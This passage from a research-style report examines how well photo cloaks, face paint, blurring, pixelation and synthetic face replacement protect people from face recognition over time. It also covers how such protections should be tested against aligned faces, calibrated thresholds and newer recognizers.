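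The way they built it makes the history harder to read as a story of waiting. CLIP as OpenAI released it, with no training on faces, put the right name to 83% of clean pictures in the test. For users with LowKey cloaks it still managed 71%. OpenAI published CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so anyone who had thought to try it could have seen through most LowKey cloaks immediately. When the researchers trained it on face collections, accuracy on clean pictures rose above 95%, but most of its resistance to the cloaks disappeared. They recovered much of it by averaging the two sets of weights:

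final weights = 0.6 × face-trained weights + 0.4 × original weights

The mixture got 92% of clean pictures right and made errors on 16% of the pictures of LowKey users.

The more accurate face recognizer was easier to fool. A recognizer that had been trained on different data and made different mistakes defeated LowKey. This matters for forecasts because the error rates NIST publishes measure how well software recognizes unaltered faces. Those rates may fall for years without a particular cloak breaking, or a cloak may break in a month when they hardly change.

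Better evidence on how protections hold up over time comes from outside face recognition. One study altered pictures from ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph, to fool four well-known models from 2015. The alterations changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The study then tested the altered pictures on 14 later models, including these five.

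| Model | Published | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-16) | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The damage from these alterations shrank from 68 percentage points to 26 in five years, even though nobody had designed the later models to resist them. The researchers call the old alterations nearly ineffective by the end, but that is an overstatement, because 26 points is still a large loss. The decline was also uneven, with a 2019 model doing much worse than a 2018 one. This does little to protect users, because the trainer can pick whichever available recognizer copes best.

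The claim that waiting is enough is therefore probably right that protection weakens with time, but the face experiments don't measure how long the wait would be. The figures are also hard to apply to a real search. The gallery held only 530 people, all celebrities, and one person at a time used a cloak. The system always named someone, so the experiments can't show how often a cloaked user's score would fall below a strict threshold in a search of millions. Other choices favoured the user. The researchers counted only the top match, although police might read through 50, and the pictures were already aligned, so the cloaks never had to survive alignment.

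According to ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept that no technical protection could last. The commentary itself recommends using technology temporarily while countries write laws, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider the only real remedy. Temporary protection has some value for a person who needs it for only a few months and whose likely searcher uses ordinary software. Fawkes, however, is becoming outdated. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that people could still download it in early 2026, but its developers had last updated it in May 2022, when it had over 840,000 downloads.

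### Photographs that escape the cloak

A good cloak's protection also depends on the user's pictures that don't carry it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave half of each user's photographs the old Fawkes 0.3 cloak and the other half the new 1.0 cloak, then tested the Celeb1M recognizer. It was wrong 6% of the time, compared with every time when all the pictures had the 1.0 cloak. The system needs only one gallery picture close to the new photograph, and the half with the old cloak supplied many.

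A single picture with no cloak also sharply reduced the protection. Shan and colleagues had found a milder effect, with protection falling below 39% once more than 15% of a user's pictures were clean. The trainer in their study fitted a classifier to tell named people apart, so cloaked pictures could outweigh clean ones. Having more cloaked pictures doesn't help in the same way when a system searches for the nearest match.

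This weakens Zhao's 2020 answer to Clearview. He argued that the billions of photographs online belonged to many different people, and that each user's cloaked pictures would come to outnumber the older ones. But a trainer who searches for the nearest match can rely on the older ones. The trainer can even use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared, which are enough for most adults. *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (CapeTowner, 2020) reports Ton-That's claim that Clearview had tried cloaked photographs of the reporter and that the cloak didn't interfere. He had an interest in saying so, and the test can't show whether the cloak had failed or Clearview already had clean pictures of her.

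A lasting cloak would most help people with no uncloaked pictures online, such as a baby whose parents cloak every picture from the start. These people would also need the cloak to last longest, and they or their parents would have to persuade every relative, school and sports club to use it.

### Secret cloaks, decoy accounts and platforms

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that cloaking software could use a secret random element for each user, so that a trainer who ran the tool and trained a recognizer on one person's cloaks would learn nothing useful about another's. None of the tools they tested did this, and they described how to do it as an open problem. Even if it worked, it would block only deliberate retraining, because a later recognizer that happened to read cloaked faces correctly would not need the secret.

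Cooperating accounts let a user respond after publication. Shan and colleagues proposed that she open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures of someone else, altered so that their embeddings fall where those of her own clean pictures do. A clean camera photograph of her may then match the second account instead of her first. With this method, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of her pictures in the trainer's collection were clean. The experiment assumed that she knew which recognizer the trainer used. When the researchers tuned the decoy pictures against four recognizers at once, average protection fell but stayed above 65%.

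She can add decoys at any time, even for photographs that someone copied years ago, which she can no longer cloak. But the trainer can leave out accounts created after a certain date, and a person reading the list of candidate matches would see both her name and the decoy's. The decoys also rely on cloaking, so a new recognizer may defeat them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider cooperation futile for anyone whose uncloaked pictures are already online.

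The Fawkes group hoped that social networks would offer cloaking. A network that kept the original pictures could apply the latest cloak at each download, which would mainly help people whose pictures no one had yet scraped. Scrapers in 2027 would get 2027 cloaks, but copies from 2026 would remain in circulation, and the test with half old and half new cloaks suggests that the outcome depends on the most weakly cloaked copy.

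### Cloaks from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has made cloaks stronger and easier to use. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs one photograph of the user. A generative model produces eight synthetic pictures of that person in different poses and lighting, and the software computes one mask that works on all of them. The user can add this mask to any later picture almost instantly. Older methods recomputed the cloak for every photograph or needed many real pictures of the user.

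Tests of FaceCloak used 20 pictures of each of 500 people, plus 10,000 pictures of strangers. Averaged over six recognizers, FaceCloak kept the right person from being the top match in 85% to 88% of searches. On a set of 500 celebrities, it did so in about 81%. These are high rates for software tuned on one recognizer and tested on others.

The FaceCloak tests reversed the arrangement in the Fawkes tests, putting the mask on the new picture and clean pictures of the same person in the gallery. FaceCloak therefore addresses the case where someone searches with a posted picture for others like it, for instance to link an anonymous profile to a named one. Old clean photographs don't defeat it here, because the gallery in the tests already contained clean pictures. It doesn't help when a stranger photographs the user in the street, because both the stranger's picture and the gallery are clean.

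Yahn and colleagues cite Fawkes and LowKey but don't discuss the 2021 argument, and their experiments don't address it. They checked that the mask survived blurring, noise, compression and changes of brightness and contrast. They did not retrain a recognizer on FaceCloak's output, and none of the recognition methods they tested is newer than 2021. A posted picture can't be updated, whether someone searches with it or stores it in a gallery. Using one mask for every picture adds another risk, because a trainer who worked out the mask from one photograph would have it for all of them.

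The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists 43 visual privacy filters from 2016 to 2026, most of them against face recognition. Its table records whether each filter adapts to the picture or lets an authorized person restore the original, but not whether it survives a retrained recognizer. Some of the newer filters hide identity under plausible make-up, which ordinary noise removal won't undo. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trainer can still switch recognizers or learn to detect the pattern, and they want future benchmarks to include a change of recognizer. Until developers run that test, a high protection rate reported in 2026 shows only how well a filter works against the recognizers in its paper, not how long the protection will last.

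### Changing the face in front of the camera

A person who alters her face instead of her photographs moves second, because the camera operator has to choose a recognizer before she walks past and she can choose her disguise afterwards. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this kind of evasion favours the user. Shan and colleagues were more pessimistic, because the disguises of the time needed full access to the operator's recognizer and would break whenever the operator updated it. Both points hold. The user can always respond to an update if she finds out about it, but operators seldom announce updates.

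Newer disguises are designed to work without that access. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) searched for face-paint patterns that would work for any wearer. They used only stripes and chevrons, with no stripe narrower than a sixteenth of the picture's width, so that people could paint the patterns by hand. They tuned each pattern on one recognizer and tested it on others, first by adding the paint to photographs digitally. These are the accuracies under the most effective chevron pattern for each recognizer.

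| Recognizer | Paint limited to a fixed set of colours | Any colour |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| 50-layer convolutional network, trained on Glint360K | 83.1% | 53.0% |
| TransFace, a transformer, trained on Glint360K | 70.8% | 36.4% |

The paint made an older recognizer fail almost completely, but the two trained on a large modern collection still worked much of the time. Transformers, a newer design that compares all parts of a picture with one another, gave mixed results in the wider tests. Borsukiewicz and colleagues then painted three patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. The simulations had overestimated how well the paint worked, although they mostly ranked the patterns and recognizers correctly. Such a simulation could help someone choose between patterns, but they should expect less protection than it predicts.

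Even with face paint, the wearer can adapt to the operator's recognizer only while the operator is searching live. An operator who stores the footage can search it again years later with a better recognizer, and the wearer can't change the paint in a recording. A demonstrator whose paint defeats the cameras on the day is then in the same position as someone who posted a cloaked photograph. Face paint therefore protects best against operators who search once and delete the footage.

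## Testing whether altered photographs still defeat current systems

Nobody can strengthen a cloak after the picture has been copied, so a user needs to know before posting how well it works against the systems people run. Published protection rates often don't measure this. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how the developers of thirteen cloaking methods from 2021 to 2026 had tested them, mostly by reading their code. Of the evaluations they could read, only the one for TIP-IM, from 2021, detected and aligned the faces before scoring them. Some developers shrank the whole photograph to the recognizer's input size, and others cropped it to the detector's box around the face. Ten of the thirteen used the same four thresholds, and three had released no evaluation code.

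Success rates from such tests are hard to compare even with one another. Two of the thirteen papers report results for an older method, AMT-GAN, on the same dataset with the same thresholds. One gives AMT-GAN's success rate against the IRSE50 recognizer as 77.0% and the other as 53.3%, and neither explains the choice that led to the difference. Yahn and colleagues reprinted the lower figure when they compared FaceCloak with competing methods.

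A more informative test prepares the photographs as a deployed system would and sets the match threshold on photographs prepared that way. It also includes recognizers that the developers didn't tune the cloak on, and compares the cloaked photograph with other photographs of the same person.

### Prepare the photographs as a real system would

The re-evaluation mainly uses two cloaks. The plain one, made with MI-FGSM, a general method from 2018, may change any colour value in the photograph by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The focused one uses the researchers' own earlier method, in which a network sets how much each pixel may change and puts most of the change on the face. They tuned each cloak on three of four older recognizers and tested it on the fourth, then averaged the results over the four possible test recognizers.

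Aligning the faces reduced the plain cloak's measured protection by 56% (from 55% to 24%) and the focused cloak's by 7% (from 93% to 86%). The plain cloak's loss fell to 36% when the researchers remade the cloak and prepared the pictures for each recognizer used for tuning as its developers had specified.

In a step-by-step breakdown, resampling accounted for about 27 of the 31 points the plain cloak lost, while cropping, which cuts away part of the cloak, accounted for only about 5. Shrinking a 256-pixel photograph to 112 pixels keeps the whole scene, whereas alignment fills the same space with a region about 199 pixels wide. The face is therefore 1.28 times larger after alignment, and the software samples the cloak's pattern at different points from those the developers tuned the cloak for.

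Small shifts in sampling easily disrupt the plain cloak's fine-grained pattern. Moving the sampling points by half an output pixel, with nothing else changed, reduced its success against one recognizer from 66% to 10.5%. The focused cloak, whose pattern is smoother, lost at most 3.5 percentage points. It weakened mainly when the size of the face changed.

Against the small recognizer in InsightFace's buffalo_s package, the plain cloak succeeded in 75% of comparisons on whole photographs, 20% on aligned faces and 10% on photographs cropped to the detector's box. Cropping to the box is therefore not a reasonable compromise between using whole photographs and aligned faces, although the researchers had predicted that its result would fall between the other two.

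When a system crops faces without aligning them, a cloak's success also depends heavily on which detector the system uses. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, cloaked 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities and compared seven detectors without alignment, keeping the recognizer the same. LowKey cloaks succeeded every time when the system and the cloaking software used the same detector, but only 22% of the time when the software used CenterFace and the system used OpenCV's detector. With alignment, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that changing the detector moved the plain cloak's result by less than one point, so testers who align the faces can worry less about the detector.

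Disguises need to be tested just as carefully, and the realistic test uses camera photographs of people wearing them. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add their best face-paint pattern to portraits, ten recognizers were right 26% of the time on average. When they painted the pattern on real people, the average was 80%.

### Set the threshold on the same kind of input

Parlayıcı and colleagues compared every pair among 500 uncloaked photographs that weren't in the test, 124,750 pairs in all, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of pairs exceeded. They repeated this for each recognizer and each way of preparing the photographs. The table compares their thresholds with the four that developers had been copying.

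| Recognizer | Copied threshold | Right value, aligned faces | Right value, whole photographs | Strangers accepted at the copied threshold, whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 5.4% |

On aligned faces, the copied thresholds accept between 0.8% and 2.0% of strangers, close to the intended 1%. Whole photographs of different people look more alike to a recognizer because they share backgrounds and framing, so they need a higher threshold. Because the photographs in this calibration were not labeled with names, it was repeated on 500 named celebrities. The pattern was the same, with up to 8.9% of strangers accepted on whole photographs.

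A threshold that is too low makes a cloak look less effective than it is, because the system declares more matches. This partly hid the effect of using the wrong input. Moving to aligned faces lowered the plain cloak's score by 19 points at the copied thresholds and by 30 at the correct ones.

The bias is reversed for impersonation, in which a cloak succeeds if the picture matches a chosen stranger, because a low threshold makes that match easier. In the researchers' own runs, AMT-GAN's success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% once they corrected the threshold. Impersonation is also the wrong measure of privacy, since a picture can match the stranger and still match the person it shows. *Flux-Guard* (2026) tests its method on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, by averaging their confidence that the altered picture shows the stranger. That average doesn't measure how often the services would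 still recognize the protected person.

A 1% false match rate suits few real searchers, so a tester should report results at several thresholds. The plain cloak worked better at a stricter threshold on aligned celebrity portraits, where it avoided a match with the person's own clean picture 37% of the time at a 1% false match rate but only 15% at 10%. Several of the people whom Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted couldn't unlock their phones by face, perhaps because phones use strict settings, even though most of the recognizers in the study could still match them. Calibrating a very strict threshold takes far more than 500 photographs, because 500 photographs form only 124,750 pairs, which would produce about 0.12 false matches on average at a rate of one in a million.

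It can be impossible to choose a single threshold for a commercial service. On Amazon's service, none of 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10 out of 100, so any threshold from 10 to 90 gave zero false matches in that sample. Over that range, the success rate of an improved version of the focused cloak ranged from 21% to 78%.

### Include recognizers that the developers didn't tune on

The four recognizers in most of these tests date from 2016 to 2019, and cloak developers have used all of them for tuning. Leaving one out of the tuning each time is a weak check if the four resemble one another. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore ran the same cloaked files through three public recognizers from InsightFace's packages that none of the cloaks had been tuned on. The table gives the share of comparisons that each cloak defeated.

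| Recognizer | Plain cloak, whole photograph | Plain cloak, aligned | Focused cloak, whole photograph | Focused cloak, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer network (buffalo_l) | 31.1% | 0.6% | 69.0% | 25.8% |
| Small network (buffalo_s) | 58.9% | 5.9% | 91.3% | 73.1% |
| 100-layer network (antelopev2) | 32.6% | 0.7% | 66.2% | 20.5% |

Alignment removed 90% to 98% of the plain cloak's measured protection and 20% to 69% of the focused cloak's. On the older recognizers, alignment had seemed to have almost no effect on the focused cloak. Three recognizers from one supplier are a small sample, and the focused cloak's results varied widely among them, so reports of protection rates should give the range across recognizers as well as the average.

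To check that their own alignment code hadn't caused the losses, the researchers repeated the test with InsightFace's detector, aligner and recognizer from start to finish. The plain cloak lost between 38 and 55 points on the three recognizers.

Results from commercial systems also favored laboratory tests that use aligned faces. On 99 photographs, the plain cloak defeated 72% of comparisons in the laboratory with whole photographs and 13.0% with aligned faces. On Face++ it defeated 13.1%. Across four versions of the cloaks, the aligned test differed from the Face++ result by 7 percentage points on average, and the whole-photograph test by 32. The aligned test was also closer on Amazon's service, but it was still off by 24 points, so a good laboratory test doesn't replace a test on the service itself.

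### Compare with other photographs of the person

Most published tests compare a cloaked photograph with the clean original of the same picture, but a real gallery usually holds other photographs of the person, taken on other days. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested cloaked photographs against such pictures for 142 celebrities, with one to nine pictures each, and counted a cloak as successful only if none of that person's other pictures matched.

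The plain cloak succeeded in about 65% of these comparisons on aligned faces, and in 37% when each cloaked photo was compared with its own original. The original is an unusually easy match because the pose, lighting and expression are identical. That comparison is a sensible worst case for someone whose clean picture is already online, but it understates the protection for someone who has posted only the cloaked version. Alignment still lowered the plain cloak's success rate by 27.5 points in the gallery test, so the choice of reference picture doesn't explain the earlier losses.

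The threshold also has to rise with the number of gallery pictures of the person. For one recognizer on whole photographs, the correct threshold rose from 0.228 with one picture to 0.322 with nine.

Yahn and colleagues searched a larger gallery in their main experiments, but their separate verification test used one photograph each of 1,000 people and scored whether the cloak changed each face into a randomly chosen other person. That test can't show whether a cloaked photograph still matches the person's other pictures.

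The gallery may also contain cloaked pictures. In *Protego*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for 20 celebrities in a collection of about 41,000 pictures and measured the share of each person's gallery pictures that the search returned. This share was 72% without cloaks and at most 1% when only the search picture or only the gallery was cloaked. When both were cloaked with a version of the method that lacked one component, the share was 79%, higher than with no cloaks.

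The cloak had moved all of a person's pictures to the same wrong place, so they matched one another. Adding the missing component, which pushes cloaked pictures of one person apart, lowered the share to 18%. Wang and colleagues scored faces cropped to the detector's box without aligning them, so these levels may not hold on a deployed system, but a test should still cover the case in which both pictures are cloaked.

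Neither experiment shows how often a cloaked person would appear in a search of millions of pictures. The test of LowKey against Amazon's service came closer because it added a million pictures to the gallery. To support a claim about police or web-wide searches, a test would need a similar gallery and a count of how often the person appears in the top 50 results.

### Measuring the loss without a threshold

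Parlayıcı and colleagues wanted a measure of the damage from alignment that wouldn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold. They used the change in cosine similarity between the cloaked picture and its clean original:

shift = cos(whole photographs) − cos(aligned faces)

A negative shift means that the cloaked face looks more like its owner after alignment, so the whole-photograph test overstated the protection.

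Suppose the correct threshold is 0.20 for whole photographs and 0.18 for aligned faces. A cloaked picture scores 0.10 against its original in the whole-photograph test, which is 0.10 below the threshold, so the cloak works. After alignment it scores 0.24, which is 0.06 above the threshold, so the cloak fails. The score has risen by 0.16 relative to the threshold, but 0.02 of that comes from the lower threshold, which would affect any picture, cloaked or not. The remaining 0.14 is the size of the shift (0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14), which doesn't depend on the thresholds.

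A difference between success rates can hide how large the effect is. Suppose three cloaks differ in strength, both tests use a threshold of 0.20, and an alignment step raises every score by 0.10.

| Cloak | Score, whole photograph | Score, aligned | Shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | Fails both times |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 | Works, then fails |
| Strong | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | Works both times |

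The researchers tested the plain cloak with six limits on how much it could alter each colour value. Alignment harmed the cloak equally at the three limits considered here, but only the medium cloak's success rate would change.

| Largest change allowed (of 255) | Success, whole photographs | Points lost after alignment | Share of protection lost | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 82% | −0.030 |
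| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | 37% | −0.037 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | 5% | −0.028 |

Across the six limits, the points lost varied by a factor of 8.2 and the shift by a factor of 1.34. A developer could therefore make the problem seem to disappear by choosing a very strong or very weak cloak. The headline losses of 56% and 7% also each apply to a single strength setting.

The plain cloak's average shift was −0.239 on the three newer recognizers and −0.109 on the four older ones. The focused cloak's average shifts were −0.142 and −0.013 respectively, which the researchers describe as a 10.7-fold increase. That ratio is misleading because the shift on one older recognizer, MobileFace, had the opposite sign and cancelled most of the combined shift on the other three. Without MobileFace, the older average is −0.063 and the increase is a little over twofold.

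The shift doesn't measure how likely a user is to be identified. Estimating that requires a success rate at a stated threshold against a stated gallery, so a tester should report both the shift and the success rate.

### Tuning a cloak through the alignment step

If the cloak fails because its developers tuned it on the full photograph, they can tune it on the aligned face instead. The researchers' software aligns the face at each tuning step, works out which changes to the aligned face would lower the match score, and traces those changes back to the pixels of the full photograph. It also shifts the facial landmarks slightly at random, because detectors disagree about where they are, and uses the full photograph in about half of the steps so that the cloak still works on the unaligned image.

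On aligned faces and the four older recognizers, this raised the plain cloak's success from 24% to 75% and the focused cloak's from 86% to 98%. Random resizing, with no knowledge of alignment, gave about half of the focused cloak's gain. On the three newer recognizers, the plain cloak's success rose from 1–6% to 39–62%, and the focused cloak's from 21–73% to 78–98%.

The gains carried over to commercial services. At Amazon's documented threshold for a match, the plain cloak's success rate rose from 8% to 54% and the focused cloak's from 18% to 74%. Even at 74%, about one picture in four would still match its original.

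LowKey was already tuned through alignment in 2021, and TIP-IM's developers tuned and tested their method on aligned faces the same year. When Parlayıcı and colleagues tested TIP-IM both ways, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned faces. The usual test, on whole photographs, had placed it far behind three other methods, but the realistic test, on aligned faces, placed it among them. Developers who chose from the published rankings could have passed over one of the better methods.

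Adding newer recognizers to the tuning set also helps. With one added, the protection from a version of the plain cloak tuned through alignment rose from 60% to 86% against the 100-layer network, which was not used in tuning. These experiments didn't include recognizers retrained on cloaked pictures, so they show how much of the lost protection developers can restore against existing recognizers, but not how long it will last.

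### Telling a real decline from a bad first measurement

Suppose a developer reports that the plain cloak defeats 55% of comparisons, and several years later a proper test of the same files on the recognizer in buffalo_l finds 0.6%. Progress in face recognition explains only part of that drop. A proper test on the older recognizers would have given 24% at the start, so about 30 of the 54 lost points were never real protection. If a user needed a cloak that worked at least half the time, this one never met her requirement.

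The focused cloak's success rate appears to fall from 93% to 26%, but the starting figure should be 86%. Correcting the input alignment accounts for 7 of the 67 lost points, and changing the recognizer accounts for the other 60. A tester who changed the recognizer first and then corrected the alignment would attribute 24 points to the recognizer and 43 to the alignment. Because the size of the alignment error depends on the recognizer, no fixed correction can be subtracted from old published rates.

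Testers should use aligned faces throughout. They should run the original cloaked files on the recognizers that existed when the cloak came out and on each later one, setting a separate threshold for each. The cloak's failure date is the release date of the first recognizer that pushes its success below the level the user needs. Mixing aligned and whole-photograph tests can also make a cloak wrongly seem to have become stronger. For example, TIP-IM would seem to have improved if a tester compared its 17.8% from an old whole-photograph test with 42.9% from a new aligned one.

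Repeat tests should use the original files, because remade cloaks can perform differently. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made cloaks with the released code for DiffAM, a published method that adds make-up to the face, they measured 31.6% success at impersonation, against the 75.8% its developers had reported. They traced most of the gap to the cloak-making step but couldn't fully explain it. When they remade their own cloaks on a second machine with different software versions, success rates differed by up to 6.3 points. If cloaks are remade for each test, a five-point drop between two years could therefore come from a change of computer or software.

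Their results across recognizers don't show how quickly cloaks stop working either. The researchers tested recently made cloaks on old and new recognizers at the same time, so the differences partly reflect how much the newer recognizers differ from those used to tune the cloaks. With commercial services, nobody outside the company can run last year's software. A developer who wants to know when a cloak stopped working on a service has to test the service when the cloak is released, keep the files and raw scores, and repeat the test on a schedule.

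## Testing whether blurred, pixelated or replaced faces can be identified

Blurring, pixelation and face replacement, unlike cloaks, aim to remove identifying detail from the picture. How long these protections last depends mainly on how much detail they remove, because a better recognizer can extract more information from the detail that remains but cannot use detail that is gone.

### What each method leaves in the picture

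Pixelation divides the face into square blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average colour. On a greyscale face of 224 by 224 pixels, blocks of 16 by 16 reduce 50,176 values to 196 averages. A person may not recognise the result, but the averages still differ between faces. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which leaves a smoothed copy of the face. A searcher can apply the same blur or blocks to clear photographs of known people and train a network on the results to identify obscured faces.

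A solid mask gives every pixel it covers the same colour. If it covers the whole face, no future recognizer will be able to tell two people apart by the masked region, and software meant to restore the face can only invent a plausible one. A bar across the eyes hides far less. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) cites earlier work that reached 99% recognition when the alterations covered only the eyes and the top of the nose.

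A synthetic face can keep a little or a lot of the original, depending on what the generator receives. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) describes a generator of each kind. DeepPrivacy, from 2019, removes the head and generates a new one from the surrounding picture and the positions of seven points, including the eyes, nose and shoulders. RiDDLE, from 2023, converts the original face into a list of numbers, alters the list with a password and generates a new face from the altered list.

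### Training a network on obscured faces

McPherson and colleagues collected 66,033 pictures of 530 celebrities and set aside ten of each person for testing. For each method of obscuring faces, they altered all the pictures and trained a network on the ones not set aside. One method was P3, a photo-sharing system that encrypts the larger numbers in a JPEG file and leaves the smaller ones public.

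| Alteration | Right person first | Right person in top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels | 65.3% | 79.1% |
| Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| P3 at a recommended setting | 40.0% | 58.4% |
| Random guessing | 0.2% | 0.9% |

They also tested YouTube's own face blurring on 40 people, with eight training photographs and two test photographs of each. The network identified the right person 57.75% of the time, compared with 95% without the blur. The researchers could not identify the blurred faces by eye.

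These searches were easy in one respect, because the network only had to choose among people whose clear photographs it already had. A social network or a suspicious employer is more likely to be in that position than a stranger searching the web. How much a block hides also depends on the size of the face. McPherson and colleagues point to a newspaper photograph of a police raid whose blocks seem to be 12 by 12 pixels. Those are smaller than the blocks their network could identify faces through, but they would hide more on a small face.

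### Searchers who know more or less about the alteration

Hao, Güera and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, varied what the searcher knows about how the faces were altered. They again used pictures of 530 celebrities, and trained networks on clear faces alone, clear faces and faces altered in other ways, or clear faces and faces altered exactly as in the test. The table gives the share of faces that one of their two networks identified.

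| Protection | Trained on clear faces | Also trained on other alterations | Also trained on this alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Strongest blur | 0.7% | 15.2% | 81.1% |
| Strongest pixelation | 0.4% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Scrambled JPEG data | 0.2% | 0.4% | 78.4% |
| Average of ten similar faces | 1.2% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Generated face | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

The strongest blur looks as safe as the strongest pixelation when tested with an ordinary recognizer, but training a recognizer on that blur restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. Training also helps a searcher who doesn't know the exact blur, since the second network, trained on other alterations, identified 43% of the most heavily blurred faces.

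The pixelation result is surprising because only nine distinct values remained in each picture. Identification may have relied largely on skin tone, hair and lighting. Hao and colleagues also divided each celebrity's pictures between training and testing, so photographs from one event could have been in both sets. A picture from a new occasion might be harder to identify.

The averaging method, called *k*-same, groups each face with the nine most like it and publishes one average for all ten. If everyone contributes a single picture, no recognizer can link an average to the right person more than one time in ten. The celebrities had many pictures each, so that guarantee may not have held here, though the measured rate stayed below one in ten. The researchers gave every generated face the same age, sex and skin tone. Only the positions of seven facial points varied, and these presumably explain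 an identification rate about 45 times better than guessing. Training barely raised that rate, which suggests there was little left to learn.

Hao and colleagues also trained a network to turn altered faces back into clear ones and tested it on people it had never seen. A recognizer that had only clear photographs of these people identified 36.7% of the faces restored from the strongest blur, compared with 0.9% when given the blurred faces directly. After restoration, it identified 0.6% of the faces with the strongest pixelation and 0.5% of the averaged faces. Blur therefore fails even for people the restoring network was not trained on, while coarse pixelation held up in this test. Celona and colleagues mention a separate study by Todt and colleagues on reversing anonymisation, and they count resistance to reconstruction among the measures of privacy.

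### Synthetic faces against newer recognizers

In October 2025 Labarbarie and colleagues tested four replacement methods, including their own, on pairs of LFW photographs of the same person. They replaced the face in one photograph of each pair and compared the result with the unaltered one. At the match threshold they used, at most 0.1% of comparisons between strangers would count as matches.

| Method | FaceNet | ArcFace | AdaFace |
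|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 90.96% | 99.06% | 99.62% |
| RiDDLE | 0.314% | 0.628% | 0.384% |
| G²Face | 0.105% | 0.628% | 1.082% |
| iFADIT | 1.152% | 1.711% | 1.187% |
| Labarbarie and colleagues' method | 0.279% | 0.559% | 0.489% |

The miss rate on unaltered photographs fell 24-fold between FaceNet and AdaFace, from 9.04% to 0.38%. Over the same step, the match rate for faces replaced by G²Face rose tenfold. The match rates for the other three replacement methods showed no steady rise, which is encouraging for their durability.

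A replaced face that keeps nothing of the original should match it about as often as a stranger's face does, or 0.1% of the time. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test of 2,864 comparisons, of which about three would match by chance. G²Face had 3 matches with FaceNet and 31 with AdaFace, and iFADIT had 49 with ArcFace, so chance explains the lowest figure in the table but not the higher ones.

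That doesn't prove the generators left part of the person's identity in the image. The researchers set the threshold on unaltered photographs, where many of the strangers differ in sex, age or skin tone. A replaced face often keeps such traits, and recognizers wrongly match strangers who share these traits more often than random strangers. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to compare each replaced face with other people of the same sex, age and appearance.

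Either way, a match tells the searcher something. It multiplies the odds that two photographs show the same person by

match rate for the right person / match rate for strangers

For iFADIT with ArcFace, the right person is about 17 times as likely to match as a stranger (1.711% versus 0.1%). Someone searching a million people learns almost nothing from a match, because about 1,000 strangers match too. Someone who has already narrowed the picture down to ten people starts with odds of 1 to 9 on each, and a match raises those odds to about 17 to 9, or a 65% chance. The right person would match for fewer than one picture in fifty.

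The larger doubt is that all three recognizers were trained on ordinary photographs. So was the recognizer used by the least informed searcher in Hao and colleagues' experiment, and heavy blur also looked safe against that searcher. The generated faces in that experiment still resisted identification after a recognizer was trained on them, but they came from older generators that received much less information from the original face. Until someone trains a recognizer on the output of the newer methods, their low match rates show only how well they work against today's recognizers.

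### Faces that a key can restore

All four methods in that comparison let the operator recover the original face later, such as for a criminal investigation. Labarbarie and colleagues' version uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Running the model backwards turns the photograph into noise-like numbers. A secret 128-bit key then determines which of them change sign, and the model draws a new face from the result. If the numbers are 0.8, −1.3 and 0.4 and the key flips the first and last, they become −0.8, −1.3 and −0.4. Flipping the same ones again restores the original numbers.

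With the right key, the restored face matched the person's other photograph 38.8% of the time using FaceNet and about 70% using the two newer recognizers. A key that was wrong by one bit produced a different realistic face, which didn't match. So the published picture still contains enough information to identify most of these people, and their privacy depends on keeping the key secret. Guessing the key is infeasible because there are 2^128 possibilities, but someone could steal or leak it. If an operator used one key for a whole archive, a single theft or leak would expose every picture, and nobody can change the key on copies that others have saved.

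The other three differ in what a thief would need to recover the original face. G²Face hides the original face inside the new one and requires no key, so anyone with the software can try to recover it. Its restored faces matched 76% to 80% of the time with the newer recognizers. RiDDLE recovers a usable face only with an extra data file, which the operator then has to guard. iFADIT's restored faces matched about 1% of the time at best, so a stolen key poses little risk, but the key is also of little use to the operator.

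In their survey, Wei and colleagues treat reversibility as separate from privacy, since a method can hide a face well and still be reversible. That separation is reasonable at release, but over ten years the key that restores the face adds another way for the protection to fail, which no measurement of recognizers will predict.

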